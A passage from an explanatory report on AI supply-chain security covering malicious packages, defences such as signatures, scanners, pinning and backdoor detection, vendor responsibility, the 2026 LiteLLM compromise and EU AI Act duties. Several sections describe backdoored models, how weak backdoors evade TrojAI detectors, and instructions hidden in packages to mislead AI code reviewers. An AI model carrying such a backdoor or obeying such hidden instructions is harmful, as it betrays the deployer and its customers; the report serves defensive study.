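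Amazon also warned that attackers use generative AI to write convincing packages and may hide instructions in them to mislead AI systems that review code. A count of corrupted AI components would include neither case, because AI would be the attackers' tool in the first and the target of their deception in the second.

### What people say in surveys

In a JFrog survey of 1,508 people, 97% claimed some form of governance over the AI models their organisations use, while 53% said they hosted models from public registries. The margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points if the respondents were a random sample. But vendor surveys generally recruit through online panels, and that margin doesn't account for differences between panel members and everyone else.

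The wording matters more, because "some" governance could mean software that blocks unapproved models or only a policy document. The Adelaide researchers found no hash checks in code that loads flagged models. This doesn't disprove the 97% figure, but it makes the figure hard to treat as a measure of protection.

By contrast, few businesses reported checking their suppliers in the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which asks a random sample of businesses much the same questions every year. The share that said they had reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers was 13% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. In 2025, 7% had looked at their wider supply chain. These figures include many very small firms and cover suppliers in general, so they can't be compared directly with JFrog's. They are still a reason to be careful about assuming that checks are nearly universal.

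In the World Economic Forum's surveys of business leaders for its annual cybersecurity report, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. If these figures are roughly right, more companies can now notice a corrupted component, so reported cases should rise even if attacks do not.

In an Endor Labs survey of more than 600 IT professionals about open-source malware, 88% said the first few days after a package's release are the riskiest, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Open-Source Software Malware Surging* (2026). They may well be right, since registries removed most of the malicious releases of 2026 within hours, but the survey recorded opinions about risk rather than actual attacks.

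Surveys can't count attacks that respondents don't know about. The furniture retailer's head of security could say whether she has a policy on models, but she might not know that LiteLLM came with an agent framework her engineers chose. If her base model had a backdoor that she didn't know about, she would honestly report that nobody had attacked the model.

### What developers report

Developers' public discussions reflect daily experience more closely than surveys do. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, first released in December 2025. They searched for words such as "vulnerability", labelled some of the results by hand and trained a classifier on them. The keywords appeared in only about 1% of the discussions, but with the classifier the researchers identified 312,868, or 14%,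 as related to security.

Security discussions on GitHub more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, then reached 83,561 in 2024. On Hugging Face they rose from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024. But Hugging Face only introduced discussions in late 2022, so that year's figure covers a few months at most. The site also grew from roughly 100,000 models at the end of 2022 to over a million in September 2024. The researchers don't report what share of each year's discussions concerned security, which would show whether security discussions grew faster than other discussions.

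The researchers also define a security issue much more broadly than an attack, as anything, deliberate or accidental, that undermines a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the sample of 753 posts they read, the most common problem was incompatibility, found in about 35% of posts, such as a program that crashed because it didn't recognise a file type. Dependency problems appeared in 24%, most often because a project used an outdated package with a known flaw. That group also included reports of malicious packages, but these were less frequent.

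The classifier also mislabeled some posts. While drawing the sample, the researchers rejected 116 posts, or 13.3%, because they had nothing to do with security. An error rate of that size wouldn't create a tenfold rise, and Nguyen and colleagues reasonably say that it doesn't threaten their main results. Their method of reading posts from the whole period together is a bigger limit on measuring a trend in attacks. They can describe what developers worry about, but not whether malicious components became a larger part of it. They also chose their projects in January 2025, too early for any of the attacks of 2026.

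Only 320 of the discussions mentioned a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly recorded flaw. The researchers take this as a sign that official records miss many flaws. Part of the reason must also be that problems such as a crash caused by the wrong file type don't normally get a CVE number. GitHub issued 2,903 CVE numbers in 2025, up from 509 in 2020, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, but more organisations used its service each year, which may explain part of the increase.

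### A verdict on each claim

**Malicious packages of all kinds** have probably increased over several years, and Sonatype's count for the first half of 2026 was high. The size of the increase is unknown. Sonatype and ReversingLabs contradict each other on both 2024 and 2025, and a few spam campaigns can determine whether a year looks like a record. The number of packages that steal secrets is a better measure, and it seems to have held steady into early 2026 before rising.

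Attacks on AI packages are likely increasing. The main evidence is that attackers compromised several well-known AI projects in 2026 and few in earlier years. An increase is much less certain for models, because the only trend data is a 6.5-fold rise that JFrog reported for 2024, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement. There is no data over time on poisoned datasets or deliberately altered weights.

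The evidence doesn't settle whether AI components account for a growing share of attacks or harm. By Sonatype's figures, Hugging Face models made up about 0.2% of malicious packages in one quarter, but no earlier quarter was measured the same way. The attacks on LiteLLM show that the harm can be serious, but TeamPCP and the worms' operators also attacked ordinary software in the same months. AI's share could have stayed the same while attacks on all software increased.

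## What the available defences have been shown to stop

The furniture retailer's head of security has to choose precautions whether or not attacks are becoming more common. The evidence for the usual recommendations is uneven. Researchers have tested package scanners on thousands of real malicious releases, but the evidence for signatures and waiting periods comes mainly from working out whether they would have stopped known attacks.

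### Bills of materials

A bill of materials helps a company check whether it uses a component it has heard is corrupted, but does not block anything by itself. After the October attack on LiteLLM, a retailer with a current bill of materials for every system could have searched for version 1.107.0 in minutes instead of asking each team.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out what a list of components for ordinary software should contain. The US cybersecurity agency issued it in July 2026 with partners in countries including Australia, India and Japan. It replaces an American version from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

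In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary guideline that adds fields for AI systems to the ordinary software bill of materials. A model's entry should give its producer, version and hash, the model it derives from and how its makers trained it. A dataset's entry should give its sources, its hash and the steps used to collect, clean and label it. The list should also describe how data moves between the system and outside services. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guideline to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

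If developers had filled in such fields, companies could have traced many of the models trained on LAION-5B. But under the guideline, anyone without a model's file should record its hash as unknown, and the retailer would have to do this for every model it reaches through its gateway. The G7 group also decided against a separate field for how much a system can do without human approval, though one would have been useful for an assistant that issues refunds.

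Erfan and colleagues generated lists for Hugging Face models, found many empty fields in them, and scored each list for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, which overstates how complete the lists are because every list earned 20 points for basic format fields. Even the worst list scored 46.6. On average, the lists earned about 5.9 of the 30 points for matters such as training data, limitations and risks. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description of the model.

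Some of the gaps may come from the tool that generated the lists. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although Hugging Face's standard template for model cards has a section on uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect the results. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were repackaged or quantised copies, so a high score doesn't mean the source is trustworthy. The researchers generated all the lists themselves, so the study doesn't show how many developers supply one.

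The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a list of components is not enough unless companies connect it to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners. This is harder for models than for packages. The University of Oxford's GCSCC reports a significant gap in the world's records of AI vulnerabilities, so a scanner may have few known vulnerabilities to check a listed model against.

### Signatures and attestations

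A developer signs a release by using a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Customers can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed this exact file.

Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that developers sign models with Sigstore. This free service ties each signature to an online identity, such as an email account or a release pipeline, and records it in a public log. Developers then have no long-lived signing key to lose, and a laboratory can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

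SLSA, a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation, grades the attestations that describe how a file was built. Build level 1 requires an attestation to exist, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key where the builds can't access it. The levels don't measure whether the source code was safe to build.

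Attackers uploaded malicious versions of Durable Task and pantheon-agents directly to PyPI. A customer who required an attestation from each project's own pipeline would have rejected the files. This defence works only if the project normally issues attestations and the customer's installer checks them.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began preparing to sign its releases. Dholakia and Jaff wanted customers to be able to detect altered files in a registry, moved tags, and releases published with stolen registry credentials. They didn't list hijacked pipelines, and the October attacker used one to give malware a valid signature.

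In October, a stricter check could still have rejected the container image by comparing the source repository named in its build records with the real one, because the records named the lookalike. This check wouldn't have helped Tensorlake's customers, because the attacker had put the malicious files in the company's real repository.

A signed model can also have a backdoor from its training. Signatures are more useful for preventing someone from swapping the file afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, points out that different teams often handle each stage of training and store the model in between, when an insider could alter it. The Coalition therefore advises developers to sign each checkpoint and verify it before the next stage. It also recommends recording every data source, with hashes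 and a description of how the team processed the data. Such a record can reveal later changes to the data, but not poison that was already there.

Checks of a model's origin seem to be rare, since Nguyen and colleagues found none in the public code they studied.

### Package scanners

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detection tools on the same 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 harmless packages from npm. The table shows five of the tools. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the study's counts and its figures for precision, the share of a tool's alarms that were correct.

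| Tool | Malicious releases caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The tools differ so much because harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A program may run a system command to compile code or to steal a file, for example. Packj flags any package that uses a sensitive function, so it catches almost all malicious packages but also flags so many harmless ones that its warnings are nearly useless. GuardDog looks for stronger evidence, such as code that reads private data and then sends it over the network. IntelGuard and SocketAI use the same language model, but IntelGuard also gives it examples of known malware for comparison.

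Nearly half of the packages in the test were malicious, whereas most new releases on a registry are harmless. Suppose one release in 1,000 is malicious and GuardDog scans 100,000 of them:

Real attacks caught: 100 × 0.899 ≈ 90

False alarms: 99,900 × 0.0246 ≈ 2,460

Only about one alarm in 28 would be real. The true share may be higher, because the harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than others. Even so, this estimate helps explain why a registry might not remove a package as soon as a scanner flags it.

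The study may also overstate how well some tools work. The researchers used two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, to find the suspicious code that experts then reviewed, so the selection may have favoured malware those tools could recognise. Many malicious packages also contained identical code under different names, so a tool that recognised one could get credit for all of them.

Detection tools can quickly become less effective as malware changes. SAP's decision-tree version caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to attackers writing shorter, simpler code that looks more like ordinary software. Disguised code can defeat many of the tools, though about 80% of the malicious releases did not use it.

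Credential theft was among the harder behaviours to detect because legitimate login software uses the same functions. This is a serious weakness, since credentials were the main target in the attacks on LiteLLM and agent-framework.

About 82% of the malicious releases declared a script that runs during installation. npm now blocks unapproved scripts by default, which closes this route, though attackers could move their code elsewhere in the package.

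### Model scanners and safer formats

There is less evidence on model scanners. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reported that the scanners it evaluated missed some models already known to be malicious, and that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

The tool PickleBall works out which functions an AI library needs to load its models and blocks all others, rather than trying to recognise malicious code. In its developers' tests, it stopped every malicious model but also failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones. A company that relied on it would need another way to load those models, and an impatient engineer might turn the protection off.

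Safetensors avoids this trade-off, but it protects only the weights file, not Python code elsewhere in the model's repository. Some of the programs in Nguyen and colleagues' study explicitly allowed such code to run.

### Backdoor detection

From 2020 the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded TrojAI, a programme to find and remove backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models.

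The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method as models grew, but it needs much more computing power.

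The evaluators measured each detector by its ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all achieved a perfect score of 1. But every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors lowered scores much less, by a median of under 0.05.

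Twelve models are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the result still matters because an attacker can do damage with an unreliable backdoor. The most effective backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment with coding agents worked about half the time, so it would not have qualified for the main test in TrojAI's 2024 round.

The evaluators also trained simple classifiers to detect an active backdoor from a language model's internal activity. These scored 0.998 on average when the poisoned response had come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. But the classifiers learned from examples that contained the trigger, so the retailer could train one only if it had already found the backdoor and knew its trigger.

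Detectors can also raise false alarms when a clean model has learned an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that looks like a backdoor. Their performance was sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models, such as the number of passes through the data, so a good score in one round was a weak guide to performance on a model trained by someone else.

Even when a detector correctly identifies a backdoor, removing it is still an unsolved problem. Deleting parts of the model or training it further can weaken the backdoor, but Reese and colleagues say defenders can't be certain that the model is clean. The programme didn't cover agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. The retailer's outside providers run much larger models and don't share the weights, so the retailer couldn't use weight analysis on them.

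The Coalition for Secure AI suggests monitoring systems while they run. Engineers record which functions, files and network connections a system normally uses, then look for departures from that pattern. This could reveal an agent that downloads a script from an unknown address. It would probably miss an assistant that approves a fraudulent refund, because approving refunds is part of the assistant's normal work. The Coalition gives an example of this monitoring but doesn't report a test of it.

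### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A pinned system keeps installing the same version of a component until somebody changes the setting. LiteLLM says pinning is how its official container image escaped the March attack. In October the attacker corrupted the image itself, so pinning could protect only customers who had pinned an earlier image.

Pinning a version number isn't always enough, because an attacker may be able to change what the number points to, as happened with Trivy's tags. On PyPI nobody can replace a published file, but a project could add new files to an old release, for example to support another type of computer. An attacker with a stolen token could have used this to reach customers who had pinned that release. PyPI began limiting such additions in July 2026.

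The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning dependencies with hashes as well as version numbers. The installer then rejects any file whose hash isn't listed, whatever its name or tag. Pinning already seems common among LiteLLM's users, judging by the fairly few downloads of the malicious October version.

Pinned systems still need updates, and an engineer might install one during an attack. A waiting period reduces this risk by delaying installation until a release reaches a set age, such as one day. Dholakia and Jaff planned to adopt one for LiteLLM's own dependencies after March. The table shows what a one-day wait would have done in several known cases.

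| Malicious release | Time until somebody caught it | Avoided by a one-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | Yes |
| Tensorlake | About 11 minutes | Yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | 104 minutes | Yes |
| torchtriton, 2022 | About five days | No |
| postmark-mcp | About a week | No |
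| XZ Utils | About five weeks | No |

The Tensorlake figure is the time to detection, so the answer for Tensorlake assumes that npm removed the release within the day. The figures for the other four recent releases measure the time until PyPI quarantined or removed them. A wait that applies only to packages would not have protected a customer who downloaded LiteLLM's October container image, so container images need a separate rule.

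This is strong evidence for waiting, which is an easy precaution, but the table contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Waiting does not protect against malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait. It is even less useful against a backdoored model, because anyone is unlikely to find the backdoor within a day.

Waiting also delays security fixes. SC Media reported that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. If the fix had come out at the time of disclosure, a customer with a one-day wait would have had at most 12 hours to install it, and a customer with a three-day wait would have been too late. Engineers can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but they must then check that a release described as a fix really is one.

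Early users discover some attacks by running into them, as happened with LiteLLM in March. If everyone waited, those attacks could also take longer to find.

### Coverage of the attackers' aims

The available defences cover changes to a model's behaviour less well than the other two aims. Several can stop somebody from swapping a model after its release, but only backdoor detectors check the weights for harmful behaviour. Their results are least reassuring for the large models that companies rent.

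| Defence | Running code on the victim's machine | Stealing credentials | Changing a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected systems afterwards | Helps identify which credentials to replace | Helps only if the list names the corrupted model or dataset |
| Signatures and attestations | Can stop direct uploads, but not a hijacked pipeline | Same protection against malicious packages | Can stop a swapped model, but not one poisoned in training |
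| Package scanners | The better tools caught 90–94% in one test | Weaker when the code resembles login software | Don't examine weights |
| Safetensors | Prevents code in the weights file from running | Prevents theft by such code | No protection |
| Backdoor detectors | No protection | No protection | Mixed results on smaller models; untested on the largest |
| Monitoring | May reveal unusual activity | May reveal data leaving the system | Likely to miss harmful use of normal functions |
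| Pinning with hashes | Blocks unexpected changes | Blocks unexpected changes | Blocks changes to downloaded models, but not to hosted ones |
| One-day wait | Would have avoided the five recent releases above | Would have avoided the same releases | Little protection |

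## How vendors divide responsibility for security

In an AI supply chain, it is often unclear who has to apply each of these defences. The furniture retailer can pin its packages, but it can't revoke a token stolen from another company. That company can revoke the token, but may not know that the retailer exists.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when companies were already building programs partly from components that others had written.

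### Two accounts of many hands

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that online AI services divide responsibility further. Companies used to control the components they bought. Now a model provider keeps running its part on its own computers, so each company usually controls only part of the finished product.

A company's "accountability horizon" is the point in its supply chain beyond which it can't see. A retailer that lets an AI model issue refunds, for example, knows its direct suppliers and perhaps some of their suppliers, but little beyond that. It doesn't know how the provider trained the model, and the provider doesn't know that the retailer lets the model issue refunds, so neither can properly assess the risk of the complete system.

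The parties also have unequal power. The retailer may depend on one provider for its whole assistant, while the provider has many other customers and can offer a non-negotiable contract. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want each company to be accountable for what it controls. They base their argument on law and the structure of the industry, and deliberately make no concrete proposals.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Most accepted that their work could contribute to harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job. One researcher compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components took only partial responsibility for the framework he used, and thought the client who deployed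 the service was ultimately responsible.

The researchers trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each person can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also makes it normal for people not to ask what happens outside their own part. One interviewee had to state on a privacy form how his company secured its storage, which he considered the IT department's job.

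The interviews mostly concerned bias and misuse, not attacks, so they may understate how much engineers care about security. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company worried about security flaws because they would make his company look bad. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited part of it through their own contacts.

Later work has mostly extended these ideas without testing them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes gaps between organisations in its framework of 20 themes, but cites Widder and Nafus for them. Oxford's GCSCC (2026) separately found that growing reliance on outside components makes it harder to establish who is accountable. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on relationships between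 organisations as underdeveloped. Nobody seems to have measured how often divided responsibility leaves a security problem unfixed.

### Licences, terms and contracts

The retailer's suppliers put much of what they do and don't promise in writing. The table compares five documents of the kinds the retailer would encounter. LiteLLM's free edition is under the MIT licence, and Trivy, the Aqua Security scanner at the start of the March attack, is under the Apache licence.

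| Document and version | Security | Warranty | Notice of changes | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence (undated standard text) | No duty | None; software comes "as is" | None | Authors accept none |
| Apache licence 2.0 (January 2004) | No duty | None, unless a distributor chooses to offer one | Anyone who alters a file must mark it as changed | None, unless the law or a written agreement requires it |
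| PyPI's terms of service (March 2025) | Users must protect their own accounts | None; service comes "as is" | No promise to warn people about a changed package | Largely excluded |
| OpenAI's business terms (November 2023, since revised) | OpenAI runs a security programme to protect customers' data | Service should match its documentation | OpenAI lists withdrawal dates for old models separately | Generally capped at the customer's payments over the previous twelve months |
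| Amazon's shared-responsibility statement (undated web page) | Amazon secures the cloud; customers secure what they put in it | Not covered | Not covered | Left to the customer agreement |

Cobbe and colleagues found that providers commonly reserve the right in their terms to change or withdraw a service, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through its use. Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about software licences in the 1990s, but providers can now also alter a product after customers have built on it.

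A cap on liability can leave the deployer with most of the loss. Suppose the retailer pays a model provider $500 a month, and a security failure at the provider costs the retailer $200,000. A cap of twelve months' payments would limit its claim to:

$500 × 12 = $6,000

That is 3% of the loss. If the failure began in a free package, the licence would normally offer nothing.

The retailer could ask for better terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), advises organisations to put security requirements into contracts and set out who is responsible for what. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists terms such as the right to audit a supplier, limits on training with customer data, and plans for keeping a service running. A large bank may get such terms from a major model provider, but a furniture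 shop probably won't.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. The retailer's requirements can pass through its consultancy to the gateway's maker, but not to a volunteer whose package the gateway includes.

### Borrowing from the cloud

Several groups want AI companies to copy the way cloud companies divide security work. The opinion piece *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (Security Boulevard, 2026) sums up the cloud rule as "you control it, you own it, you document it". Independent auditors then report on whether a supplier's controls meet a common standard. The article proposes dividing AI systems into four layers and requiring evidence wherever one company's work meets another's.

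The Coalition for Secure AI's governing board approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) in May. The framework is meant to identify who is accountable across the AI industry, including for risks in the model supply chain. The coalition's members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have an interest in how responsibility is divided. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* also assigns controls by role and recommends independent assessments that cover only the parts each company is responsible for.

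These lists would settle some ordinary questions, such as who replaces a leaked key. They work less well when a problem comes from a combination of parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks appear only when technologies from different suppliers interact. If the retailer's fine-tuning makes a weak backdoor in the base model more reliable, both the laboratory and the retailer have contributed to the problem. Responsibility is much easier to divide between a cloud company and its customer, because the company controls the building and the hardware while the customer controls its own program.

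### Who could have stopped the March attack

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM passed through several organisations, and more than one had a chance to stop it. The table is based on the organisations' own accounts where possible.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security | By 1 March, that an attacker had got into its systems | Revoke every exposed credential at once | Nothing to free users beyond the licence; paying customers had contracts |
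| LiteLLM | From 20 March, that Trivy had carried malware | Replace its PyPI token and keep the scanner away from it | Nothing to free users beyond the licence; paying customers had contracts |
| PyPI | By its own account, 79 minutes after the upload, when the first report arrived | Quarantine the package sooner | A service "as is" |
| An agent framework that used LiteLLM | That its settings accepted new LiteLLM releases | Accept fewer versions and warn its users | Usually nothing beyond its licence |
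| A deployer | That it installed new releases automatically | Use a lockfile, wait before updating, and limit the keys on each machine | Whatever it had told its customers and workers about their data |

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company disclosed a first break-in on 1 March and then replaced its credentials incompletely. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the replacement took several days, during which the attacker could have used an old token to steal new ones.

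Aqua's paying customers had better protection. Aqua released their version of Trivy through a separate pipeline, updated it later than the free one, and reviewed new code for security before adopting it. The company found no sign that the attack had reached the paid version. On 20 March, Aqua told free users which versions were safe and gave them advice. According to Robert's *Trivy Act IV*, Aqua's fuller technical account came thirteen days after the attack, by which time LiteLLM had lost control of its package.

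LiteLLM had about four days between the first advice and the attack on its users. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gave another warning on 23 March, the day before the attack. If LiteLLM had replaced its PyPI token in time and kept the corrupted scanner out of its pipeline, the attackers' copy of the old token would have been useless.

The agent framework's maintainers could have required one exact version of LiteLLM, but then a developer couldn't have installed the framework alongside a package that required a different version. Maintainers of shared packages therefore tend to accept a range of versions and leave the exact choice to whoever builds the final application. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that reading LiteLLM's public code wouldn't have helped the application's developer, because only the package on PyPI was corrupted.

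LiteLLM and PyPI disagree on how long PyPI took to quarantine the package. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, which would mean PyPI quarantined the package before it received the first report. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads compared with the 46,996 reported elsewhere. PyPI has the registry's records, which is a reason to prefer its figures, but the disagreement remains unexplained.

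PyPI compared the downloads with normal traffic of about 1,700 a minute:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute, or 46% of normal traffic

46,996 ÷ 46 minutes ≈ 1,020 a minute, or 60% of normal traffic

In both sets of figures, roughly half of all installations automatically selected the newest version. Most of the users who installed it this way could have avoided the malware by using a lockfile, regardless of what Aqua and LiteLLM did.

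People harmed by the attack have mostly sued the company they dealt with. Mercor, which hires contractors to help train AI models, lost personal data after the attack and faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to Bindley's *USA* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists claims including negligence and breach of an implied contract. One complaint, which ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five Lawsuits Mercor Data Breach Litigation Breakdown* describes as a simple negligence case, names only Mercor. Another also accuses LiteLLM and the compliance company Delve of negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

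These allegations show whom the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to sue, not who was legally responsible. LiteLLM's licence may not resolve the claim against it, since Mercor's contractors never agreed to it. But the contractors would still have to show that LiteLLM owed them a duty of care.

### Who should carry the duty

One view is that the duty should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* supports a version of this, dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without excusing the organisation that uses the system. In March, Aqua could have protected everyone further down the supply chain by revoking a few credentials. However, the best-placed party is much easier to identify after an attack. Aqua could say that LiteLLM should have protected its own token, and LiteLLM could say that Aqua should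 have warned it more clearly. Supporters can reply that rules could assign duties to particular jobs in advance. For instance, anyone who can publish a package would have to revoke exposed credentials within a fixed time. Such rules would reduce disputes, though they would miss attacks that the rule-makers hadn't foreseen.

Others would hold the deployer responsible because it chose the components and profits from the result. A customer who loses money through the retailer's assistant shouldn't have to track down the developer of a date package. But Cobbe and colleagues warn that if the law makes companies vouch for things beyond their accountability horizon, which they can't check, some will pretend that they have checked. This objection is weaker for packages than for models. The retailer can use a lockfile and limit what each key can do without knowing how LiteLLM handles security internally,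 but no comparable precaution would protect it from a backdoor in its base model.

A registry such as PyPI can protect all its users with one decision, but it can't check everything by hand. PyPI receives 700–800 new projects a day, and its report names two security specialists, whose jobs depend on outside funding. Automatic scanners raise many false alarms, and holding back suspicious releases would also delay some urgent fixes.

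Registries could do more through default settings, without having to approve every release. Many of their safeguards depend on users to act. PyPI recommends waiting periods and lockfiles, but developers have to set them up. It also recommends that maintainers use trusted publishing, but users have to check the resulting attestations themselves. Hugging Face provides a scanner but leaves the final judgement to the user.

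Registries have sometimes gone further. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication from everyone who publishes packages, and npm now blocks unapproved installation scripts. PyPI can also quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted users report it, as it did after attackers corrupted the package telnyx in the same campaign. This saved an administrator's time, but telnyx stayed available until enough reports had come in. The quarantine took 117 minutes from the first report, compared with 72 minutes for LiteLLM.

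The remaining position is that volunteers who give software away owe its users nothing, because they offered a gift under a licence that made no promises. If they faced lawsuits, many might stop maintaining their packages, which would leave users less safe. Yet a victim's loss is the same whether or not the software was free, and much free software doesn't come from volunteers. Aqua and LiteLLM, for example, are companies that give away one edition and sell another. Defenders of volunteers can limit the exemption to people who don't profit from their work, but it would be hard to decide whether that includes someone who accepts donations or maintains a package during paid working hours. Businesses that depend on a volunteer's package would still need to help protect it, because a token stolen from a volunteer is as dangerous as one stolen from a company.

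These positions can overlap. Aqua, LiteLLM and a deployer with a lockfile could each have blocked the March malware alone, so giving one of them a duty doesn't justify releasing the others. A Jotwell review of Cobbe and colleagues' work notes that the problem of many hands has also prompted calls for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. That would make it easier for victims to get compensation, but someone would still have to decide which company pays.

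### Reporting a flaw in a model

Companies can share responsibility for a flaw only if they know they are discussing the same one. Ordinary software has a system of identifiers for this. The corrupted Trivy release is CVE-2026-33634, and the malicious LiteLLM versions are OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The LiteLLM record lists the package and its registry in machine-readable form, so a scanner can compare it with a company's bill of materials.

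Flaws in a model's weights have no settled equivalent. If the retailer discovered that its model approves any refund request containing a certain phrase, it could tell the laboratory that trained the model, the group that converted it, and Hugging Face. None of them has an agreed duty to warn people using other copies. Those copies may have different names and hashes, and further training may have weakened the backdoor in some but not others.

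CVE numbers cover software used with AI, such as a library that runs code when it opens a model file. It is less clear what should count as a flaw in the model itself. A hidden trigger seems an obvious case, but models also give wrong answers and sometimes obey harmful requests even when no attacker has changed them. Giving every such failure a number would make the serious ones harder to find. Models are also harder to repair, since a laboratory can't remove a flaw by deleting lines of code, as a package's maintainer usually can.

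A widely used naming scheme for packages can already identify a particular version of a model on Hugging Face. Hosted models would need more than this, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. In 2025 a large group of researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer.

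## What the law requires in different jurisdictions

Laws mostly assign security duties by role, such as selling software, training a very large model or running an essential service. One company can have several of these roles, while a volunteer who maintains a package often has none. EU laws in particular apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so an American or Chinese supplier may have to follow them.

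### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attacks, and lists poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components among the threats. It would cover a bank's loan model like the one in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' 2022 example. The provider must take measures against poisoning "where appropriate", but doesn't have to prove that the model is clean, and such proof may be impossible.

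These duties have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

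The furniture retailer's assistant isn't high-risk, because deliveries and refunds aren't on the Act's list. But if the retailer bought a finished chatbot and used it to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the chatbot's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary. The original provider would no longer have a provider's duties for that system but would have to cooperate and supply information.

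Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A laboratory that publishes an open general-purpose model therefore needs such an agreement, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source package for handling dates doesn't. Recital 89 only encourages the exempt developers to publish model cards and similar documentation.

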